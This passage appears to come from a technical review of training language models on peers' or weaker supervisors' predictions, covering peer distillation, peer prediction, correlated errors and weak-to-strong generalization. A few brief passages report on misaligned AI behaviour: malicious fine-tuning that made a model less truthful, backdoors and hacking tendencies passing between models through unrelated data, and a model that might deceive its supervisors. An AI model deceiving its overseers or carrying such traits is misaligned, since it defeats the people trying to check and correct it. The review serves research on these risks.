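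Gu and colleagues' explanation is that a student learns little from a teacher whose predictions are too unlike its own. They measured how many of the ten most probable tokens a teacher and student shared. With the teacher held fixed, students with more overlap gained more from distillation (correlation 0.89). Specialists that train separately become less alike, whereas the overlap between the peers stayed above 0.90. The correlation comes from a single benchmark, and the students had also trained at different sampling temperatures, so overlap may not be the only cause.

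This qualifies the earlier point that a peer is useful only if it differs, since two models can also differ too much. The image segmentation networks that came to agree on 97% of pixels could learn little more from each other. Here, separate practice keeps producing new differences between the models, and the exchanges keep those differences small.

### Three models and a joint answer

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains language models without checked answers. It uses three models from different families, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. The models answer each question in random order, with the earlier answers included in each model's prompt. The method treats the last answer, y_N, as the joint answer because the model that wrote it has seen all the others.

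Each earlier answer yᵢ gets a score for how much it helps its own author predict the joint answer to question x:

rᵢ = log pᵢ(y_N | x, yᵢ) − log pᵢ(y_N | x)

The score sets the weight of that answer in training:

αᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(rᵢ/3))

If a model's answer raises the probability the model gives to the joint answer from 10% to 50%, the score is 1.61 and the weight is 0.37. If the answer lowers that probability from 10% to 2%, the score is −1.61 and the weight is 0.63. Answers that make the joint answer less likely therefore get larger updates.

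These larger updates make outlying answers more likely, because every model except the last trains on its own text. Feng and colleagues instead describe them as corrections that bring a model closer to the group. If all the weights were equal, the updates would average zero, because answers sampled from a model match its own soft label on average. With unequal weights, the average update favours the answers that predict the joint answer least well.

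The method still worked, so the gains may come from something else. The last model trains on the joint answer at full weight. If its training prompt contains only the question, it learns to produce on its own an answer that it wrote with its peers' help. The models change places after every pass through the data, so different models get this training. Sampling the answers at a temperature below 1 would also sharpen the models' predictions.

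The table averages accuracy over the three models. The vote-trained models learned from one randomly chosen response that gave the majority answer.

| Training | SimulEq (simultaneous equations) | MATH-500-Numeric | MultiArith (arithmetic word problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 15.6 | 26.0 | 64.4 |
| Own answers | 15.3 | 26.6 | 64.7 |
| Majority-vote answers | 15.6 | 26.2 | 65.6 |
| Peer-Predictive Self-Training | 18.6 | 28.1 | 68.8 |

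The gains over the original models are 3.0, 2.2 and 4.3 points. Some individual gains are too small to trust, such as Gemma's 0.9 points on MultiArith, where its results varied by about 3 points between runs. All the methods trained the models on the test questions without the correct answers.

The majority-vote comparison is also fairly weak. It uses ordinary fine-tuning with settings chosen for the peer method, whereas TTRL votes again after each update and lowers the probability of responses that disagree with the majority. Voting across all three models isn't a good alternative either, because their abilities are so unequal. Before training, their joint vote scored 72.9% on MultiArith, below the 85.8% that Qwen scored alone.

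### A target built from shared changes

Shared Residual Distillation makes a soft target from several unchecked solutions. In *Learning from Unverified Peers via Shared Residual Distillation* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026), one model samples four solutions to each problem. Two serve as "peers" and the other two as training texts.

A frozen copy of the original model then predicts each next token of a training text four times. It sees the problem alone (q₀), the problem with an unrelated problem's solution (q_c), and the problem with each of the two peers (q_A and q_B). The unrelated solution is a control for the general effect of having an extra solution in the prompt. For each possible token v, the effect of peer A is

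d_A(v) = log(q_A(v) / q_c(v))

δ_A(v) = d_A(v) − Σᵤ q₀(u) · d_A(u)

The second line subtracts the average effect over all tokens. If δ_A and δ_B have the same sign, the method keeps whichever is closer to zero. If they have opposite signs, it keeps neither. The result, r, adjusts the original prediction:

target(v) ∝ q₀(v) · exp(r(v))

Suppose a training text has reached "Each number from 0 to 127 has", and the next token is the number of binary digits. With made-up probabilities, the calculation is:

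| | 7 | 8 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone, q₀ | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| With an unrelated solution, q_c | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| With peer A, q_A | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| With peer B, q_B | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Effect of A, δ_A | 1.75 | −0.32 | −1.25 |
| Effect of B, δ_B | 1.34 | −0.52 | 0.94 |
| Shared change, r | 1.34 | −0.32 | 0 |
| Target | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.07 |

The target moves from 8 to the correct 7, and does not reflect the peers' conflicting effects on 6. Chen and colleagues report a real case with this sentence. The model gave 7 a probability of 18% without a peer and more than 99% with either one, and the target gave it 99.8%. Later arithmetic errors led both peers to wrong final answers. When Chen and colleagues forced the model to write 7 and let it continue alone, it solved the problem.

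They trained three Qwen3 models on about 29,000 mathematics problems. The scores are average accuracy on the AIME competitions of 2024 to 2026.

| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 11.0 | 19.1 | 21.4 |
| Majority-vote rewards (TTRL) | 12.1 | 20.6 | 22.4 |
| Rewards from checked answers | 11.7 | 21.9 | 23.1 |
| Self-distillation with reference solutions | 12.0 | 24.6 | 33.3 |
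| Shared Residual Distillation | 16.2 | 45.5 | 54.4 |

It is surprising that a method without answers beat two methods that have them by more than 20 points. The amount of training doesn't explain the gap. Chen and colleagues tested both forms of distillation after 50 steps and both forms of reinforcement learning after 300, when the reinforcement learning runs had sampled 12 times as many solutions, each up to eight times as long. But those runs used a fifth of the learning rate and barely improved the models even with correct answers, so they are weak baselines. The choice of step also matters, because by step 100 the new method's score had fallen from 45.5 to 31.9 on the 4B model, though only from 54.4 to 53.6 on the 8B model.

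The 4B model's responses also grew from an average of 4,671 tokens to 7,537. Length alone can't explain the improvement, since self-distillation with reference solutions produced longer responses (9,562 tokens) but scored much lower. However, Qwen3 models have a mode for long reasoning, which Chen and colleagues switched off for training and testing. Some of the gain may come from recovering the ability to reason at length instead of learning anything new from peers.

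### Does agreement explain the gains?

Chen and colleagues varied the target on the 4B model:

| Target | Average AIME score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 45.5 |
| Changes relative to q₀ instead of the control | 41.0 |
| Average of the two changes, random entries set to zero | 38.6 |
| Average of the two changes where their signs agree | 37.5 |
| Average of the peers' probabilities | 35.9 |
| Average of the two changes everywhere | 34.0 |
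| Full method without a cap on the loss | 22.2 |

Averaging the peers' changes and keeping only the entries where they agreed worked no better than keeping the same number of entries at random, so the agreement test itself showed no benefit. Using the smaller of two agreeing changes instead of their average raised the score by 8 points.

Capping the terms of the loss made a much larger difference. The loss is the KL divergence from target to student, which sums q log(q/p) over all possible tokens, where q is the target's probability for a token and p is the student's. Following earlier work on self-distillation, Chen and colleagues cap each term at one millionth, or one ten-millionth for the 8B model. A term is positive when the target gives a token more probability than the student does. Once such a term reaches the cap, it is constant, so it no longer pushes the token's probability up.

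In the example above, a student that still predicts (0.20, 0.70, 0.10) would normally have gradients of −0.36, 0.33 and 0.03, and training would raise the logit for 7. With the cap, the gradients are 0.09, −0.06 and −0.03, so training lowers the logit for 7 and raises the other two. If the code follows the published formula, the student moves away from the change that the peers share.

Without the cap, the student does move towards the target, but the method gained only 1 to 3 points over the original models, compared with 5 to 33 points with the cap. The large gains are therefore poor evidence that a student learns what its peers agree on. One possible explanation for them is that the frozen copy, with a solution in its prompt, has less need to explore, so moving away from its predictions encourages longer and more careful reasoning.

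The 4B model scored 39.1 after training with pairs of correct peers, 40.8 with mixed pairs and 43.4 with pairs that were both wrong. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that wrong solutions contain useful steps, but the results could also mean that the peers' content mattered little. The three runs used different problems, because pairs of wrong answers are more common on hard ones, so the order of the scores is weak evidence for either explanation.

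When a checker is available, wrong solutions can be used as examples of what to avoid. In *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) also use a model's own samples as peers, but first sort them into successes and failures with a checker. Of the prompts they tried, one with two successes and one failure produced the teacher scores that best matched the checker's verdicts.

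### Rewarding informative answers without knowing the truth

The score in Peer-Predictive Self-Training comes from peer prediction, a method for encouraging honest reports when nobody can verify them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models in its original form, where more informative answers earn higher rewards. A third model, called the expert, predicts one model's answer A_t before and after seeing another model's answer A_s. The author of A_s earns

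log P(A_t | A_s) − log P(A_t)

Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and "yes" and "no" are equally common. If both answer honestly, they agree on 68% of the questions. An expert that knows this, and assumes honesty, raises its prediction for the second model from 50% to 68% in favour of whatever the first one answers. The first model's average reward then depends on its strategy:

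| Strategy | Agreement with the peer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Give its own answer | 68% | 0.07 |
| Always answer "yes" | 50% | −0.07 |
| Give the opposite of its own answer | 32% | −0.21 |

No part of this calculation uses the correct answers. Lying costs the model because its peer's answers depend on the truth too.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium when models share the same prior beliefs about how everyone's answers are related. This means that no model can gain by being the only one to change its strategy, and they also prove that no other equilibrium gives the models a higher reward. A second theorem shows that the guarantee holds approximately without shared beliefs if the group of models and experts is large and varied.

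In this theory, an "honest" model reports what it believes, even if that belief is false. If the two models in the example made exactly the same mistakes, they would always agree and earn 0.69 per question, ten times what they earn when their errors are independent. The reward can't distinguish shared knowledge from a shared misconception. The guarantee also doesn't rule out other equilibria with equal rewards, such as one in which every model swaps "yes" and "no" and the expert expects it. The proof also assumes that each report depends only on the model's own belief about the answer. In practice, models might coordinate on some other feature of the question that a weak expert overlooks.

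Peer prediction did well against deliberate deception. After malicious fine-tuning had made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model less truthful, training on peer-prediction scores restored most of the lost truthfulness, even when the expert had only 135 million parameters. Judges with 135 million and 7 billion parameters both worked less well. But the models answering the questions were four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, which would presumably share many honest mistakes that the experiment wasn't designed to correct.

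### How often different models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies can still make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
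|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more when they came from the same company or had the same base design. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their companies and base designs differed, so better peers may be less independent.

Some of this agreement is harmless. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same answer, and some of these cases turned out to be faults in the test. Agreement above chance is also a low standard, because people write wrong options to be plausible, and some mislead every model.

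How often two models accept the same false claim matters more for peer training. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured this in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, using 15 models that judged true and false claims. On average, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims. For some pairs, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

The models' judgements were also read from their internal activations with simple classifiers. With one type of classifier, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation was also lower across families, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The correlated-error formula for two models shows why the effect is small.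 If both models have an error rate of 20%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Differences in accuracy between pairs can easily outweigh this reduction, so a more accurate peer may be more useful than an unrelated one.

Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without any true labels. If two models both accept that 5 is less than 9 and also that 5 is greater than 9, they share at least one error. This check misses errors when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, and a filter on agreement would pass those errors too.

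### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Models with a common origin can also pass on traits unrelated to the training task. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a teacher that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls as well. According to Nature Asia, a misaligned teacher passed on harmful behaviour in the same way, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

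Cloud and colleagues at first reported that a teacher's traits pass to a student through unrelated data only when both share the same base model. According to Nature Asia's summary of the version published in *Nature* in April 2026, this happens mainly when the two are the same model. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports an exception in which positive sentiment about subjects such as New York City and Ronald Reagan passed between model families through normal-looking text. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that a trait corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activations, and that transfer between models is weaker because the part of that direction that leaves traces in unrelated text is largely specific to each model.

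This does not require soft labels, because the number sequences were sampled text and so acted as hard labels. A preference for owls slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that Schrodi and colleagues traced most of the transfer to a few "divergence tokens", at positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. Leaving those positions out of the loss removed most of the effect.

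Soft labels can transmit a teacher's preferences more directly. Even if a text never mentions bears, a teacher with a preference for them may give "bear" slightly more probability at many positions, and soft labels include that probability. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) tested this by distilling a preference for bears into Pythia-160M, a small language model, using only the teacher's most probable tokens at each position. Transfer was strongest with 5 to 30 tokens. With the top ten, removing 43 animal names from the loss greatly reduced the transfer but didn't eliminate it. Much of the preference was therefore transferred through those names, and some through the probabilities of seemingly unrelated tokens.

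It is still unclear how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to training with LoRA matrices. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that a backdoor, a tendency to hack and better letter counting could all pass between models, but the results were sensitive to the exact setup.

This transfer is strongest between models that share a starting point, as they do in most of the peer methods above. The science specialists all came from Qwen3-8B. The text and image specialists were copies of one model, which helped them learn from each other and made it possible to merge them. Checking their final answers would catch a wrong calculation, but not an unwanted trait that leaves those answers unchanged.

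## Can a weaker model's predictions train a stronger one?

People train chatbots partly by judging their answers. This works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones, which becomes harder as models grow more capable than their supervisors. The problem is difficult to study directly because researchers would need correct answers that the supervisors lack. Burns and colleagues therefore proposed studying it with a weak model in place of the human supervisors. They use the term weak-to-strong generalization for cases where a strong model trained on a weak model's flawed labels becomes more accurate than the weak model. If this happens, a strong model might do the same with flawed human labels.

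A weaker model's predictions might be enough to train a stronger one if the stronger model learned most of what it needs during pretraining. The weak labels would then only have to show it which task to do.

### Performance gap recovered

The experiment has three steps:

1. Train a small model on true labels and use it to label new examples.
2. Train a large model, the student, on those labels.
3. For comparison, train another copy of the large model on true labels.

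The main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (large model with true labels − supervisor)

In one experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier with 56.6% accuracy on ImageNet. A student built on a stronger vision model reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with true labels. It therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between AlexNet's accuracy and its own accuracy with true labels, a PGR of 41.5%. A smaller student reached only 60.7% with AlexNet's labels but had a higher PGR, 57.8%, because it reached only 63.7% with true labels.

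The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, and the student's pretraining used up to ten million times more computation than the supervisor's. In reward modelling, a model predicts which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 text classification tasks | Above 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | A loss that rewards the student's confidence |
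| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, above 40% for some similar-sized pairs | Passing labels through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, and rarely above 20% | First training the student on the conversations without ratings |

Students almost always beat their supervisors, but reward modelling, the task closest to how companies train chatbots, had the weakest results.

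PGR also doesn't account for how good the strong model was before training. On chess, some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without any extra training. In *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), the supervisor scored 43.1% on multiple-choice questions. The student scored 73.8% before training, 74.7% after training on weak labels and 81.2% after training on true ones. The PGR is 83%, although the weak labels improved the student by only 0.9 percentage points. *Trust Functions* instead measures progress from the student's own starting score, which gives 12%.

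### Why a student can beat its supervisor

With unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible student would copy its supervisor exactly, including its mistakes, and its performance gap recovered (PGR) would be zero. In practice, Burns and colleagues found that students often improved at first and then started to learn the supervisor's errors. On the text tasks, stopping training when accuracy on true labels peaked raised PGR by 15 points. Larger students agreed less with the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

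Training on weak labels can also improve a model's internal representations. A linear classifier on top of the student, fitted to true labels, averaged 72% accuracy before the student trained on weak labels. A new classifier fitted afterward reached 78%, while training the whole student on true labels gave 82%.

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student can outperform its supervisor in three ways. In the first, both models are linear and have a penalty on large weights. A supervisor whose penalty is too small fits the noise in its training labels, and the student's penalty can remove some of that noise. Suppose the signal and the noise both have a variance of 1, and each model has twice as many training examples as input features. By their formulas, a supervisor with a penalty of 0.1 has an avoidable error of 0.60, and a student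 with a penalty of 0.3 lowers it to 0.49. A supervisor with the ideal penalty of 0.5 would have an avoidable error of 0.41, and no student of this kind could improve on it.

The second way is for the student to have a penalty better suited to the task. In the third, which is closest to what Burns and colleagues hope for, the task has an easy part specific to it and a hard part it shares with many other tasks. The supervisor can learn only the easy part, but a student that learned the hard part in pretraining can learn the easy part from the supervisor and combine the two.

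Other theory concerns the limits. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that

|student's error − supervisor's error| ≤ C · √(disagreement)

where C is a constant and the errors and the disagreement are all KL divergences. The student can't be much worse than its supervisor if it copies it closely, but it can't be much better either. Since training reduces the disagreement, it also reduces the possible gain.

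A similar bound applies to calibration. On a yes-or-no task, the student's calibration error can differ from the supervisor's by up to 10 percentage points when their disagreement is 0.01, and by up to 31 when it is 0.1. The bound is therefore informative only for students that closely copy their supervisor, and those students would also be overconfident if the supervisor was.

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows in a statistical model that more data does not remove the weak supervisor's bias, as with any biased teacher.

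### Combining the supervisor's soft label with the student's hard one

In the auxiliary confidence loss of Burns and colleagues, the target probability of "yes" for a yes-or-no question is

(1 − α) · w + α · ŝ

Here w is the supervisor's soft label, and ŝ is the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The weight α rises from 0 to its maximum over the first fifth of training. The maximum is 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

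Suppose the right answer is "no", the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, and the student gives it 0.3. Ordinary training would move the student toward 0.7. With α at 0.5, the student's prediction is rounded to 0 and averaged with the supervisor's 0.7, so the target is 0.35 and the student keeps its correct answer. The target would stay below 0.5 unless the supervisor were completely certain of "yes". Even a probability of 0.99 would raise it only to 0.495.

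This works only because the student's label is hard. With the student's unrounded 0.3 as a fixed soft label, the target would be 0.5. The student would move there, the next target would be 0.6, and the student would keep moving until it reached the supervisor's 0.7, so mixing in its own soft label would only slow down the copying.

The same arithmetic can preserve a mistake. If the right answer is "yes", a student that starts at 0.3 still gets a target of 0.35 and stays wrong, although its supervisor was right. The supervisor has the most influence early in training. With a maximum α of 0.5, a weak label of 0.7 can raise this student's target above 0.5 only during about the first 11% of training. After that, the student's prediction on this question can cross 0.5 only if training on other questions moves it.

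Reinforcing a model's own answers can also lead it to answer "yes" to everything. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues set the rounding threshold so that half of the examples in each batch round to "yes". This adjustment requires knowing how common each answer is and is practical only when there are few possible answers. It made little difference for most pairs of models but helped significantly in a few cases.

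The confidence loss raised the median PGR on text tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest supervisor and the strongest student. The student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. When the two models were closer in size, the loss sometimes lowered accuracy, perhaps because the student's own predictions were little better than the supervisor's.

### An attempt to replicate the gain

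The research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with openly available models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. None of the three modified losses they tested was convincingly better than ordinary cross-entropy.

The confidence loss came closest, with better results on 16 of the 21 datasets. If each dataset were equally likely to go either way, a result at least this good would occur only about 1% of the time. But two tests that also took the size of the differences into account gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, which suggests that the confidence loss did comparatively badly on some of the other five datasets. Burns and colleagues also found little benefit at a similar gap in model size, so this does not contradict their result.

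EleutherAI then had the trained student relabel its own training data, and trained a fresh copy of the strong model on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement. The new labels were usually more accurate than the supervisor's, but they contained only what the student had already learned. Removing the 10% of examples where a simple classifier's predictions differed most from the supervisor's gave worse results than ordinary training.

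EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. If so, a better loss function could add little at this scale.

### Reversing the loss

Ordinary cross-entropy trains the student in the same way as forward KL. In *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that this suits distillation from a strong teacher, whose small probabilities contain useful detail, but that a weak supervisor's small probabilities are more likely to be noise. They propose instead reverse KL, which concentrates on the supervisor's most confident answers, or reverse cross-entropy, which is reverse KL plus the student's entropy.

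That argument needs several possible answers, but their experiments all had two, so there was no detail among the wrong answers to ignore. The gradients suggest another explanation. Let s and w be the student's and supervisor's probabilities of "yes", and let L(x) = log(x/(1 − x)). The gradients for the student's "yes" logit are

- forward KL: s − w
- reverse KL: s(1 − s) · [L(s) − L(w)]
- reverse cross-entropy: −s(1 − s) · L(w)

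For a supervisor that gives "yes" 0.7, these come to:

| Student's probability of "yes" | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Reverse cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.680 | −0.093 | −0.017 |
| 0.30 | −0.400 | −0.356 | −0.178 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0 | −0.178 |
| 0.98 | 0.280 | 0.060 | −0.017 |

A negative gradient raises the probability of "yes". When the student is confident that the answer is "no", forward KL has the largest gradient toward "yes", while the reverse losses have almost none. Like the confidence loss, the reverse losses therefore let a confident student keep answers that differ from its supervisor's, even when the student is wrong.

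If the supervisor gives a class a probability of 0.7, reverse cross-entropy keeps pushing the student's probability past 0.7 toward 1, where the loss is lowest. The soft label therefore acts much like an argmax label, except that the push is weaker when the supervisor is unsure.

Yao and colleagues prove that, with reverse KL, the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the disagreement between them. The proof assumes that training changes only the last layer and that some setting of that layer would give exactly the right probabilities. In their main experiments, small GPT-2 models learned which chatbot replies people considered more harmless or more helpful. Reverse KL beat forward KL for all 12 combinations of models and data, but with larger Qwen2.5 models the gains were only 0.1 to 0.2 points. The advantage was much larger when they flipped some of the weak labels.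 With 30% flipped, one student reached 90.0% accuracy with reverse KL and 81.7% with forward KL, though they ran this test only once.

Later results are less consistent. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary and reverse cross-entropy on the same two kinds of preference. Reverse cross-entropy did better for all six pairs of models on helpfulness, where accuracy was below 70%, but worse for five of the six on harmlessness, where accuracy was above 90%. This fits the paper's theory that reverse cross-entropy is most useful when the supervisor's predictions are uncertain. Shrinking every weak label towards 0.5 greatly weakens training with ordinary cross-entropy, but it doesn't change which answer reverse cross-entropy favours.

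They therefore used reverse cross-entropy for the supervisor's least confident labels and ordinary cross-entropy for the rest. This combination outperformed ordinary cross-entropy alone for all 12 pairs, by 0.03 to 3.2 points.

### Choosing when to trust the weak label

The confidence loss treats every question alike, whether or not the strong student can answer it correctly. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* first trains the student to estimate the probability that it can answer a question correctly, using true labels from other tasks. If that probability is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

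The table shows accuracy for a Qwen-14B student on science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and commonsense reading questions (CosmosQA).

| Supervisor and task | Supervisor alone | Ordinary training | Confidence loss | Selective | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 64.7 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 83.3 | 93.4 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 64.9 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 68.6 | 89.9 |
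| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 67.2 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 75.1 | 89.7 |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 83.8 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 90.6 | 93.4 |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 78.9 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 83.4 | 89.9 |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 79.1 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 83.9 | 89.7 |

On BoolQ with the GPT-2 supervisor, the confidence loss made the student less accurate than its supervisor, with a PGR of −11%. This is consistent with the loss reinforcing the student's own mistakes. The selective method produced a student more accurate than its supervisor, but recovered only 15% of the gap.

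Uzunoğlu and colleagues judge the supervisor's knowledge instead of the student's. Their trust function is a small network that takes the supervisor's internal activations at the end of its answer as input and estimates whether the answer is correct. They train it on questions with true labels, apply it to different questions of the same format, and keep only the answers with the highest scores. In the table, the first four rows are averages over five multiple-choice benchmarks, and the last is for competition mathematics.

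| Supervisor and student | Before training | Random weak labels | Most confident weak labels | Most trusted weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 1B to 7B | 65.1 | 69.3 | 69.2 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
| OLMo2, 1B to 13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 8B | 77.3 | 83.8 | 83.8 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B to 4B, mathematics | 10.9 | 19.6 | 20.7 | 22.0 | 22.9 |

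In five of the eight multiple-choice pairs, students trained on trusted labels were statistically indistinguishable from those trained on true labels, and in one they were better. Both students get the same number of examples, but the trust function can select its examples from a larger pool.

Selecting by the supervisor's own confidence worked much less well, and was barely better than choosing at random. Burns and colleagues found similar results when they kept only the 5% to 20% of labels on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when about 60% of the weak labels were right, but not when 70% to 80% were.

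Uzunoğlu and colleagues also report that a student trained this way can supervise the next, larger student, with gains at each step. EleutherAI found no such gains from relabelling, but its method had no filter based on true labels.

Both selective methods use true labels from related tasks, so they show that the ability to tell when a model is right can transfer from one set of questions to another. The trust function worked less well when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. For supervising very capable models, the important transfer is from questions people can check to questions they can't, and that change may be larger than any in these tests.

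### What the experiments leave out

Human mistakes may be much easier to imitate than a small model's. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so a capable one may be able to predict how a person would mislabel an example. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case of easily imitated errors by adding the supervisor's answer to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then match the supervisor's labels by repeating the hint. Average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from around 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss.

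One experiment compared sets of labels with the same error rate but different patterns of error. As in other experiments with wrong labels, random mistakes did little harm, but student models quickly learned mistakes that followed a simple rule, such as mislabelling the longest questions. Results with small models as supervisors may therefore overstate how well strong models would learn from humans, whose mistakes may be easier to imitate.

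The benchmarks may also be unusually easy because the strong models had probably seen similar questions and answers in pretraining. The ImageNet experiment is some evidence that this exposure isn't essential, since the student's underlying model had learned from images without labels. But knowledge that no person has written down might be harder for a model to express.

The experiments also stop once the student has learned to judge answers. In practice, developers would train another model to score well on the student's judgements, which could expose errors that an accuracy test misses. Burns and colleagues assume that the pretrained model isn't trying to deceive its supervisors. If it were, its confident disagreement would be a poor reason to overrule them.

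EleutherAI points out that developers would still have to verify that a student had generalised correctly. In these experiments, researchers can check this because they have kept the true labels. With a model more capable than its supervisors, developers would need a more reliable source of correct answers than the supervision.
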